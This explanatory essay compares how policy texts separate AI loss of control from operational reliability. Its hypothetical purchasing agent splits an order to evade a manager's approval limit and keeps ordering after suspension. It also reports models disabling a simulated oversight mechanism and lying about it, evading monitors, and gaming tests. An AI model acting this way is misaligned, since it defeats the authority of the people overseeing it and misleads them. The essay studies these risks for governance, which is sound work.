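# Loss of control and operational reliability as separate risk categories in AI governance

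## What are the two kinds of risk?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, company policies and public institutions that people use to manage the risks of artificial intelligence. Some of these risks come from misuse, in which a person sets out to do harm with an AI system. Many policy texts divide the risks that arise without harmful intent into two further kinds. The first is loss of control, in which a system acts outside the limits people set for it, or people can no longer direct or stop it. The second is poor performance, such as false statements, errors, or results that treat some groups of people unfairly, which can be described as a failure of "operational reliability".

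### The systems and the ways they fail

Both risks arise with general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many different tasks. A familiar example is a large language model, which can draft a letter, summarise a contract and write computer code. Developers train the model on very large amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour by hand. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the training objective better. As a result, even the developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does or foresee how it will fail, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts. Nobody can tell by inspecting a model whether it will get a calculation right or keep to a rule.

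An AI agent is a system that plans and uses tools to act, with little human input at each step. It may create files, fill in forms on websites or pass part of a job to another agent. If a chatbot recommends the wrong spare part, the user has a chance to notice before buying it, but an agent may buy the part before anyone notices the mistake.

A hallucination is false or invented content that a model presents as fact. Bengio and colleagues' examples include legal briefs that cite nonexistent precedents and a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that was not in any airline policy. Bias means systematically unfair results for some groups of people, as when a recruitment tool ranks women below equally qualified men. Lists of AI harms usually group bias with errors and hallucinations, but not always. Bengio and colleagues covered bias in their 2025 edition and left it out in 2026, when they narrowed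 their scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that differ from those its developers or users intend. Saying that a system has "aims" need not imply that it has wishes or feelings. Researchers mostly infer aims from behaviour, such as when a model keeps working towards a result after people put obstacles in its way.

The last term is authorised scope, which means the actions and resources that the responsible people have permitted for a system, and the limits they have set on it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separates a system's "affordances", the openings its surroundings give it to affect the world, from its "permissions", the authority to use them. For example, a password to a supplier's website is an affordance, and the rule about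 how much its holder may spend there is a permission. People often give a system more affordances than they mean it to use, so Stix and colleagues recommend granting only what the task requires. An action that helps to finish the job is still unauthorised if it falls outside the authorised scope.

### Reliability

Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which an AI system functions as its developer or user intends. A reliability failure occurs when a system does its assigned task wrongly, inconsistently or not at all. They list hallucination, basic reasoning errors, failures on unfamiliar inputs, mistakes in using tools, and breakdowns between agents that are supposed to work together. In one medical test they cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the questions. Their evidence runs to late 2025, and they say many kinds of failure had become rarer by then,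 though mistakes were still common on more complex tasks.

Taken literally, the definition covers almost everything. A company that gives an agent a spending limit intends the agent to keep to it, so an agent that breaks the limit is not functioning as intended, and the breach counts as a reliability failure. In practice, Bengio and colleagues use "reliability" more narrowly. They treat reliability and loss of control under separate headings within a larger class of "malfunctions", and their glossary defines a reliable system as one that consistently performs its intended function under the conditions for which its makers designed it. The distinction between the two risks needs something like this narrower sense, in which reliability concerns how well a system does its task.

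Policy texts have no single name for operational reliability risks. Bengio and colleagues write of "reliability challenges" and, in passing, of "operational failures". The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for developers of general-purpose AI, uses the phrase "lack of performance reliability". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "trustworthy, secure and reliable systems" in a chapter heading. The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, uses "accuracy" and "robustness". These terms are not exact synonyms. Bengio and colleagues use robustness to mean behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including under deliberate attack, so a system could be accurate in daily use without being robust.

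### Loss of control

In this report, loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, change or stop an AI system. This wording closely follows the *Code of Practice for GPAI*. Official definitions differ, mainly on whether control must also be very hard or impossible to regain.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that writers on the subject tend not to explain what control is. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This is much broader than control over a machine, so people can lose control merely because AI systems disrupt things they depend on. The definition may be too broad for sorting risks, since an agent that keeps buying the wrong parts also stops its owner from achieving a goal. Two of the paper's observations are useful under any definition, though. The first is that control depends on who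 is supposed to have it. For example, a software vendor may be able to switch off an agent that its customer cannot. The second is that control comes in levels, so people can lose it over some detail and keep it over the whole.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish loss of control from misalignment in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They argue that a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will remain controllable, but one that does not may still be under control if the safeguards around it are strong enough. Stix and colleagues think that "pure malfunctions", their term for malfunctions that do not come from misalignment, could also cause a loss of control, even if researchers had solved alignment.

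### A purchasing agent with a limit of 500 pounds

To see how the two kinds of risk differ, suppose a firm that repairs industrial machines uses an AI agent to buy spare parts. The agent can log in to suppliers' websites and pay with a company card, but a manager must approve any purchase over 500 pounds, even if it is split into several orders. A mechanic asks the agent for twenty bearings of a particular size, which cost 40 pounds each, or 800 pounds in total.

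In variant A, the agent orders twenty bearings of the wrong size at £15 each. The order comes to £300, so it needs no approval.

In variant B, the agent finds the right bearings and places two orders of ten, at 400 pounds each. The card system checks every order separately and lets both through. The parts arrive on time and the mechanic is satisfied, but no manager has approved the purchase.

In Variant C, the manager suspends the agent on a Friday because the firm is reviewing its suppliers, but the agent keeps ordering over the weekend. It orders only parts the workshop needs, and no purchase exceeds 500 pounds.

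| Variant | Are the parts right? | Did the agent stay within its authority? | Can the firm still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong part | No | Yes | Yes |
| B: split order | Yes | No | Yes |
| C: orders after suspension | Yes | No | Not by suspending it |

If the firm judges its agent by whether the right parts arrive, in the right number and on time, variant B passes and variant A fails. An audit of spending authority would give the opposite result. Because an agent can do well on accuracy and badly on control, or the reverse, the firm needs to check each separately.

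The immediate damage also doesn't determine which case is worse. In Variant A, the firm loses 300 pounds, or at least has to arrange a return. In Variant B, it may spend only what the manager would have approved. But the manager no longer has a say over large purchases, and the next split order might be one that the manager would have refused.

Uuk and colleagues borrow the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between explicit control, where a system follows orders to the letter, and implicit control, where it applies common sense to what the orders mean. The distinction fits this case because in variant B no single order exceeds the card system's 500-pound limit, but the orders still defeat the limit's purpose.

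All three variants are small. Variant B is an unauthorised action by an agent that the firm can still switch off. Variant C is closer to a loss of control, but cancelling the card would probably end it, and it would not count as one under the stricter official definitions. The example does not specify the causes. In B, the agent may have misread the limit as applying to each order, or it may have planned a way around the limit. In C, a software fault may have kept the suspension from reaching the agent. People disagree about how much such causes should count in classifying a failure.

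### What a risk category is for

In AI governance, a risk's category determines which tests a developer has to run, who is responsible, what must be reported and which remedy people expect. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes how the Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers, each with its own duties. The Act bans uses in the top tier, tightly regulates high-risk uses, requires transparency for limited-risk ones and requires very little for the rest.

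The *Code of Practice for GPAI* has a chapter on safety and security that covers only the most advanced models, currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Developers of these models who sign the Code must always assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how it could cause harm, runs state-of-the-art evaluations, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the results with measurable risk tiers it defined beforehand. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. It must also specify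 who in the company is responsible for managing the risk, report serious incidents, and justify its decision to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but CSET sees a strong incentive to sign, because regulators will presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the AI Act.

The Code separately lists hallucination, discriminatory bias and lack of performance reliability as possible sources of risk, which developers consider when they work out what else could go wrong with a model. The Code does not presume that unreliability is a systemic risk, but a developer may conclude that it is and would then have to analyse it too. For a risk outside the list of four, the developer may also use other acceptance criteria if measurable tiers do not suit it.

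How risks are categorized also affects where money and attention go. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with limited resources not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to divert effort from risks with stronger evidence. To follow that advice, a regulator needs to be able to tell which evidence belongs to which risk.

The repair firm faces the same choices on a smaller scale. For variant A, it would test the agent on a batch of past requests and count the errors. Whoever maintains the parts catalogue or supplies the model would be responsible for them, and the remedy is a refund and better data. For variant B, the firm would give the agent a request that it cannot fulfil within its spending limit, and see whether it asks the manager or finds a way round the limit. Whoever set up the card would be responsible, and the remedy is a check on total spending that the agent cannot avoid by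 splitting orders. If the firm checked B only for accuracy, it would find the right bearings in the right quantity and miss that the agent had evaded its limit. For variant C, the firm would suspend the agent in the middle of a job, as a drill, and make sure that someone can cut off its passwords and its card.

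## Where did the separation come from?

Before 2024, safety engineers, defence officials and AI researchers each made a distinction similar to the one between loss of control and operational reliability, but their distinctions were not the same. The engineers' version is the most carefully argued, although it does not separate quite the same two things as current AI policy.

### Safety engineering

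Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in aerospace and other industries, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that safety and reliability are different properties and that neither implies the other. An accident can therefore happen, she argues, even when no part of a system fails, although engineers have often assumed otherwise. Her *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) already treated reliability engineering and system safety as separate approaches.

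Nancy Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. By safety she means freedom from accidents, and she counts any event as an accident if it causes a loss that nobody planned and that people are not willing to accept. Engineers therefore judge reliability against a specification, which can leave out something that matters.

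Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999. When the probe's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals. This noise was normal, and engineers expected it. But the programmers of the onboard software had been told that such signals would mean the probe had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had missed how the two would interact. Making either of them more reliable would not have saved the probe.

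A whole system can be reliable and still be unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that makes its product very reliably while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. This example answers the possible objection that the lander as a whole was hardly reliable, since it crashed.

Her example of the reverse case is human operators who ignore a prescribed procedure. They are unreliable by definition, but if the procedure is dangerous in the circumstances, ignoring it can prevent an accident. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, the operators got into trouble by following the instructions from their training.

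Leveson also distinguishes requirements from constraints, and this part of her argument applies best to AI agents. Requirements come from the system's mission, while constraints limit how the system may pursue it. In the repair firm's case, getting the right bearings was a requirement and getting the manager's approval was a constraint, so the agent that split its order met the requirement but broke the constraint.

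The fit is imperfect, though, because Leveson separates reliability from safety, and safety is much wider than control. A model that invents a drug dose is unreliable and unsafe, but nobody has lost control of it. Her example of the disobedient operator also fits poorly, because an AI agent that prevented an accident by ignoring its instructions would be acting safely but without authority. Her method of accident analysis comes closer to the current usage because it treats safety as keeping a system under control within set bounds, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*.

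Her definition of reliability also raises a problem for general-purpose AI because, as she points out, nothing can count as a failure where nobody has specified or assumed any requirements. A car's brakes have a stated purpose and known operating conditions, but a model that people use for both contracts and poems has far fewer settled requirements, so its reliability is hard to state as one probability.

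### Military principles for AI

The US Defense Department put reliability and control into separate principles in February 2020. It adopted the recommendation of the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, that AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *A Closer Look*, a notice from the Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), gives the text. NATO followed in October 2021, when its defence ministers released the alliance's first AI strategy (Paganini, 2021, *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*). NATO's six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

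Three of the principles in each list bear on the distinction.

| Subject | Defense Department, 2020 | NATO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | "Equitable": the Department "will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" | "Bias Mitigation": "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and in data sets |
| Performance | "Reliable": AI has "explicit, well-defined uses", with testing and assurance of its "safety, security, and effectiveness" within those uses throughout its life cycle | "Reliability": "explicit, well-defined use cases", with testing and assurance of "safety, security, and robustness" within them throughout the life cycle, including through certification |
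| Control | "Governable": AI fulfils its intended functions, with the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour | "Governability": AI follows its intended functions and allows for appropriate human-machine interaction, for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and for steps such as deactivation when a system shows unintended behaviour |

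The reliability principle calls for evidence that a system works within its defined uses. The governability principle covers what happens if the system still does something unintended. A good test record satisfies only the reliability principle, because even a system that passed every test needs an off switch.

The wording separates the two categories less clearly than the headings do. Both lists put safety under reliability, which is the merger Leveson objects to. Both also begin the governability principle with intended functions, which is close to what reliability means. Bias has its own principle, so sorting failures by these lists would require three categories. The purchasing agent that bought the wrong bearings would fall under "reliable", and the one that kept ordering after its suspension would fall under "governable". The split order is harder to place because, although it is certainly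 unintended behaviour, neither principle expressly requires a system to stay within the authority people have granted it.

The Department had not formally dropped its principles by mid-2026. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons reprints them and requires AI in such weapons to be consistent with them. It is less clear how much they constrain anyone in practice. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the Department would reassess its earlier restraints.

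A review published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, also provides some direct evidence about compliance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the review, which surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a weapon or tool that uses AI. It compared their projects with a 2021 memo with six tenets that grew out of the earlier principles, though the review's director stressed that a memo is not a department instruction. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, the answers on monitoring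 matter for governability in particular, because operators have to notice that a system is misbehaving before they can switch it off.

NATO's principles look more settled. The alliance set up a review board to help put them into practice (NATO, 2022), and a later NATO strategy, which also covers generative AI, cites all six. This suggests that they still stand in 2026 as commitments by the member states rather than as law.

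### Directive 3000.09

The principles list reliability and control side by side, while the Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, connects them as cause and effect. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input, as well as semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, so most uses of large language models fall outside it.

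The original 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* defines a failure as a loss or degradation of intended functionality, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Possible causes include coding errors, human error, jamming, enemy cyberattacks and unforeseen situations on the battlefield. A failure can lead to an "unintended engagement", in which the weapon uses force against people or objects that its operators did not mean to attack, or to "loss of control of the system". On this account, loss of control is a possible result of a reliability failure. One event can therefore belong to both categories at different stages, as when a software fault keeps the purchasing agent from being suspended.

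The 2012 directive uses "loss of control" with a different emphasis from AI policy. In several passages it adds "to unauthorized parties", so the fear is that an enemy will take over the weapon. Other passages omit this qualifier, and there the phrase could also cover a weapon that nobody controls. Defence documents in general are no more consistent. Stix and colleagues found the term applied to captured weapons, stolen information and mishaps in air combat.

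The second version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system" where the old text referred to loss of control to such parties. The Department thus dropped the term "loss of control" from its main policy on autonomous weapons about nine months before governments took up the same idea at Bletchley.

The rewording left the safeguards in place. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request further operator input. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Before fielding a weapon that requires senior review, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. All of these rules assume that testing will miss some failures.

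The 2023 version also states that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not never engaging a target. Leveson describes the same compromise when she remarks that the surest way to prevent a nuclear bomb from detonating accidentally is not to build one.

The 2023 text applied at least into the summer of 2026, but a newer one may have replaced it since. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, by Scharre (2023), who had led the drafting of the original, called it the first major update since 2012. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive again and required yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator,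 wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision, especially one that compressed testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should contain.

### AI research: from early warnings to "accidents"

Early warnings about AI concerned losing control of machines that work well. In a 1951 lecture the mathematician Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people who start a machine that acts too fast for anyone to intervene had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent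 machine" could design still better machines, and that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote about "accidents" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They thought that discussion of superintelligent machines with badly specified goals tended to be speculative and imprecise, and that researchers could study accidents without it.

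Amodei and colleagues use a cleaning robot as their running example, and it shows how much they included under "accidents". The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits from an office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous. The last case is a plain reliability failure. The robot that switches off its vision is closer to the purchasing agent that split its order, since it follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. The paper sorts these problems by technical origin (a wrong objective, an objective that is impractical to check often, or trouble during learning) and not by whether people could still stop the robot. It leaves fairness out of "accidents" and lists it among other questions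 that need work.

The broad term "accident" made sense for researchers because the same training methods produce both kinds of failure, and a fix for one may help with the other. It also let people who doubted the scenarios of Turing and Good work on the same problems as people who took them seriously. The term is less useful to regulators, who can't tell from it whether a failure calls for better testing or a better off switch.

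In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments for learning agents, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind divided safety problems more finely into specification problems, where the stated reward differs from what the designers want, and robustness problems, where the agent copes badly with surprises such as changed surroundings. Their categories differ from the modern ones of loss of control and operational reliability, though the two distinctions look similar. They classed resisting interruption as a specification problem, along with merely causing side effects, but classed self-modification as a robustness problem.

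By 2019, it was common to divide AI risk into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an essay for the website Lawfare, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a person misusing a system or a system behaving in an unintended way. They added a third category, structure, for how AI changes the incentives around it and how those incentives shape the way people build and use AI. For instance, competition may push a company to deploy a system before it is ready, even though no one intends harm. Their objection applies equally to any division between unreliability and loss of control, because the same rushed deployment could cause either. But they did not divide the accident category, which still included both wrong answers and runaway systems.

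### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments split that category in 2023. For the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November, the British government prepared a discussion paper on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The paper grouped the risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It put bias under societal harms and listed weak robustness among the factors that make all the other risks worse. The summit also held a separate round table on loss of control.

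Twenty-eight countries and the European Union then signed the Bletchley Declaration, a political statement that creates no legal duties. It warns of substantial risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This wording follows the older division of risks into misuse and accidents, but replaces accidents with control. The declaration earlier lists fairness and bias mitigation among the matters governments need to address, but it has no comparable phrase for ordinary unreliability.

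The signatories also tied control to alignment, which makes their phrase narrower than the Defense Department's old one. It would exclude a weapon that an enemy has captured and, read literally, a well-aligned system whose off switch has jammed.

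## How do international reports and EU rules separate them?

After Bletchley, scientists devoted chapters of international reports to what the governments had called "issues of control", and the EU created legal duties to address them. The reports and the EU rules all distinguish control from reliability in some form, but they disagree about how to classify a present-day AI agent that breaks a rule and whether a loss of control has to be hard to reverse.

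### Three editions of the International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley agreed to support an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. All three include loss of control in a group of risks called malfunctions, but the other risks in the group have changed.

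The interim report divided malfunctions into product functionality issues, bias and underrepresentation, and loss of control. Product functionality issues covered harm caused when people misjudge what a model can do and rely on it too much. Loss of control meant a possible future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even when they are clearly causing harm.

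The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) kept this structure but shortened the headings to "reliability issues", "bias" and "loss of control". It gave eight pages to bias, compared with four for reliability. The 2025 edition defined loss of control as hypothetical scenarios in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

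In 2026 only two headings remained under malfunctions, "reliability challenges" and "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues left bias to other assessments, along with privacy, copyright and environmental effects, though they had not found that bias had become a smaller problem. They named the United Nations' new scientific panel as one body making such assessments.

Their table of reliability failures still mentions bias, giving "inaccurate and biased medical information" as an example of hallucination. A biased answer can therefore count as a reliability failure, at least if it is also false. But a recruitment tool can rank women below equally qualified men without inventing anything, and that failure has no obvious place among the table's examples.

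### Where the 2026 edition draws the line

In their chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Their executive summary keeps the slightly weaker 2025 wording, "no clear path". Suppose nobody knows how to stop a system for a week, and then an engineer finds an easy way. There was no clear path during that week, but regaining control turned out to be neither impossible nor extremely costly. Under the stricter wording, investigators might not be able to classify such an event until it was over.

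Bengio and colleagues think a loss of control would require three things. The system would need sufficient capabilities, such as hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to stop it. It would also need a propensity to use them harmfully. Finally, its deployment would have to give it the access and opportunity to do damage. They judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that existing systems were not capable enough.

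None of these conditions is about how well a system does its assigned work, although doing that work better could bring a system closer to meeting the first. One reason given for thinking current agents can't escape control is that they lose track of their progress on long tasks. Fixing this would make an agent more reliable but also remove an obstacle to loss of control.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish their scenarios from "current instances of AI behaving in unintended or undesirable ways", for which they refer readers to the chapter on reliability. By that rule, the purchasing agent that split its order to avoid the manager and the one that kept ordering after its suspension are both reliability failures, as is the one that bought the wrong bearings.

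The reliability chapter covers the first two poorly. Its table of failures has no row for breaking a limit. The nearest example is an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool, listed as a failure of tool use. Many of the chapter's remedies also suit wrong answers better than unauthorised actions. They include training on deliberately difficult inputs, fine-tuning a model to be more factual, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up information in an external database before it answers. A purchasing agent with perfect facts about bearings could still split an order. The chapter also recommends trials in a restricted environment and monitoring of how agents use their tools, which would be more useful.

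The evidence for the two categories overlaps more than their definitions do. The chapter on loss of control cites current model behaviour to show that relevant capabilities are emerging. In one laboratory experiment, some models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an early sign rather than a loss of control, which is consistent with their definition. Such misbehaviour therefore formally belongs in the chapter on reliability, although much of the discussion of it is in the chapter on loss of control.

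One example from Bengio and colleagues would fit under either loss of control or reliability. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Bengio and colleagues present this as misalignment, because the agent had learned the wrong goal. It is also a failure on unfamiliar input, which is a row in their reliability table.

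Attacks are also hard to classify. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a website or database to make an agent that reads them act against its user's intentions. Bengio and colleagues discuss this in a box in the reliability chapter. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons would probably have called a similar takeover "loss of control" to an unauthorised party.

There is still a good case for the strict definition. Experts disagree about whether the most extreme scenarios, up to human extinction, are plausible. If every disobedient agent counted as a loss of control, people could cite a split order for bearings as evidence of a catastrophic risk. The drawback is that unauthorised actions by agents that people can still stop have no category of their own.

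### The UN panel puts bias beside loss of control

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and is co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The United Nations released the panel's first findings on 1 July in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) and expects a comprehensive report in 2027.

The panel groups bias with loss of control instead of reliability. It names four prominent "alignment risks": bias, deception initiated by an AI system, sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of agreeing with whatever its user believes) and loss of control. The panel says that in all four, the system's behaviour diverges from human goals and values. Both a recruitment tool that favours men and an agent that resists being switched off fit that description. The panel also treats bias as a human rights problem, under the right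 to non-discrimination.

The United Nations panel explains false statements separately. It says a language model learns ways to change sentences that keep them fluent, such as replacing one person's name with another's. Most of these changes leave the grammar intact, but far fewer leave the statement true. A model can therefore hallucinate without having any aim that conflicts with its user's. This is a reasonable basis for separating errors from misalignment, but a weaker reason for classing bias as misalignment, because a model can also pick up a skewed pattern from its data without pursuing any aim.

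The panel does not formally define loss of control or say whether it must be irreversible. It says the risk of losing control of agents "grows significantly" as people give them more agency. It also warns that current oversight cannot adequately deal with models that hide their capabilities or recognise when someone is testing them.

The panel treats rule-breaking differently from the International AI Safety Report. It notes that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, that scientists cannot guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is already accumulating. Its discussion of control includes an agent that evades a spending limit, whereas Bengio and colleagues would cover that case in the reliability chapter. Since Bengio chaired one group and co-chairs the other, the difference may reflect how each organised its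 material more than a disagreement about the facts.

One of the panel's seven domains is titled "Management, governance and reliability", but that chapter barely covers whether models get things right. It mentions reliability problems that arise because a few companies in a few countries control the most advanced AI, which seems to refer to dependence on suppliers. Elsewhere the panel says that deception may disrupt "real-world reliability" and is also relevant to loss of control, so it does not treat the two as mutually exclusive.

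### Singapore sorts research by stage

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides research by the stage at which it is useful: assessing risks, developing systems, controlling them once they exist, and preparing society for failures that still occur. Societal resilience, the last of these, became a separate pillar in 2026 because misuse and malfunctions had grown despite efforts to prevent them.

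This arrangement does not separate reliability from loss of control, because both can need work at every stage. Research on hallucination appears under development, and research on loss of control appears first under risk assessment. The area called "control" covers monitoring and intervention for any kind of problem, not only loss of control. It includes, for example, a filter that checks a chatbot's replies for unsafe text before users see them.

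A guide for policymakers at the front of the document regroups the same research by policy area, and this grouping does separate the two ideas. "AI agents in the economy" covers reliability and security, which the contributors call leading obstacles to adoption. A separate area, "Loss of control and oversight of automated frontier AI development", concerns developers that use AI to build and supervise other AI. In this grouping, unreliable agents are mainly a problem for businesses that want to use them, and loss of control is mainly a problem inside the companies that develop the most advanced models.

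The Singapore Consensus defines loss of control in terms close to the 2025 definition, as advanced systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". It explicitly includes people passively ceding control, which Bengio and colleagues leave out of their chapter. It adds that people might deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing highly autonomous systems. A system could then be out of control while still behaving as its makers intended.

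They also connect the risk of loss of control to a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence within a field. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be highly autonomous and intelligent in its field, but they consider its risk of loss of control negligible because it could do only one kind of thing. The car could still kill people if its brakes failed. This account separates the two risks more clearly than most, but it suits general-purpose AI better than other machines. The Pentagon worried about losing control of autonomous weapons, which also have a narrow task.

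The Singapore document has no heading for bias. Unlike the other texts, though, it separates false statements into "accidental" errors and "deliberate" dishonesty. It defines dishonesty as asserting something that contradicts what a system internally "believes", and incompetence as failing to form accurate "beliefs". Suppose the purchasing agent reports that the manager has approved an order when she has not. The report reads the same whether the agent misread an email or represented the facts correctly and reported something else. Researchers can sometimes tell which happened by examining the model's internal workings, but these methods are far from dependable.

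Elsewhere the contributors trace different failures to a common cause, much as Amodei and colleagues did in 2016. They say a badly specified goal can produce a chatbot that panders to its users, a coding system that passes tests without solving the problem, or power-seeking behaviour.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act deals with the two risks through separate sets of rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

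Article 15 covers most of the reliability requirements for high-risk systems. It requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. Providers (the companies that put systems on the market) must state the accuracy levels and relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Their systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and backup or fail-safe plans may help achieve this.

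Article 10 contains the main duty on bias. It requires providers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 15 adds a narrower duty for providers of systems that continue to learn after release, who must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. They should stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

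For the recruitment tool, Article 10 requires the provider to check past hiring data for patterns that put women at a disadvantage, Article 15 requires it to measure how accurately the tool ranks applicants, and Article 14 requires it to make sure that a recruiter can reject the ranking. The recruiter can use this oversight to correct bad results even when the tool has not exceeded its authority. Articles 14 and 15 therefore describe two safeguards for one system more than they distinguish two kinds of risk.

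Neither article uses the term "loss of control". A system that did not respond to its stop button would presumably fail Article 14, but the article is written for machines that will stop if their designers give them a suitable switch. It does not discuss systems that work against their overseers.

Oversight is also harder to check than accuracy. A provider can report an error rate, but the United Nations panel found that nobody has yet made human oversight a measurable requirement with concrete expectations for intervention, reversibility and accountability. It added that having a human reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome.

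These rules would probably not cover the repair firm's purchasing agent, because buying spare parts is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The other set of rules could still cover the general-purpose model the agent runs on.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These risks are specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. The explanatory recitals at the start of the Act repeat the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about unintended issues of control, and say that a model's reliability and fairness influence systemic risks. The Act therefore treats reliability here as a factor that can raise or lower other risks.

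The Code of Practice, which helps developers comply, follows the same approach. It defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition sets no condition about whether control can be recovered. The Code lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes, but requires none of them.

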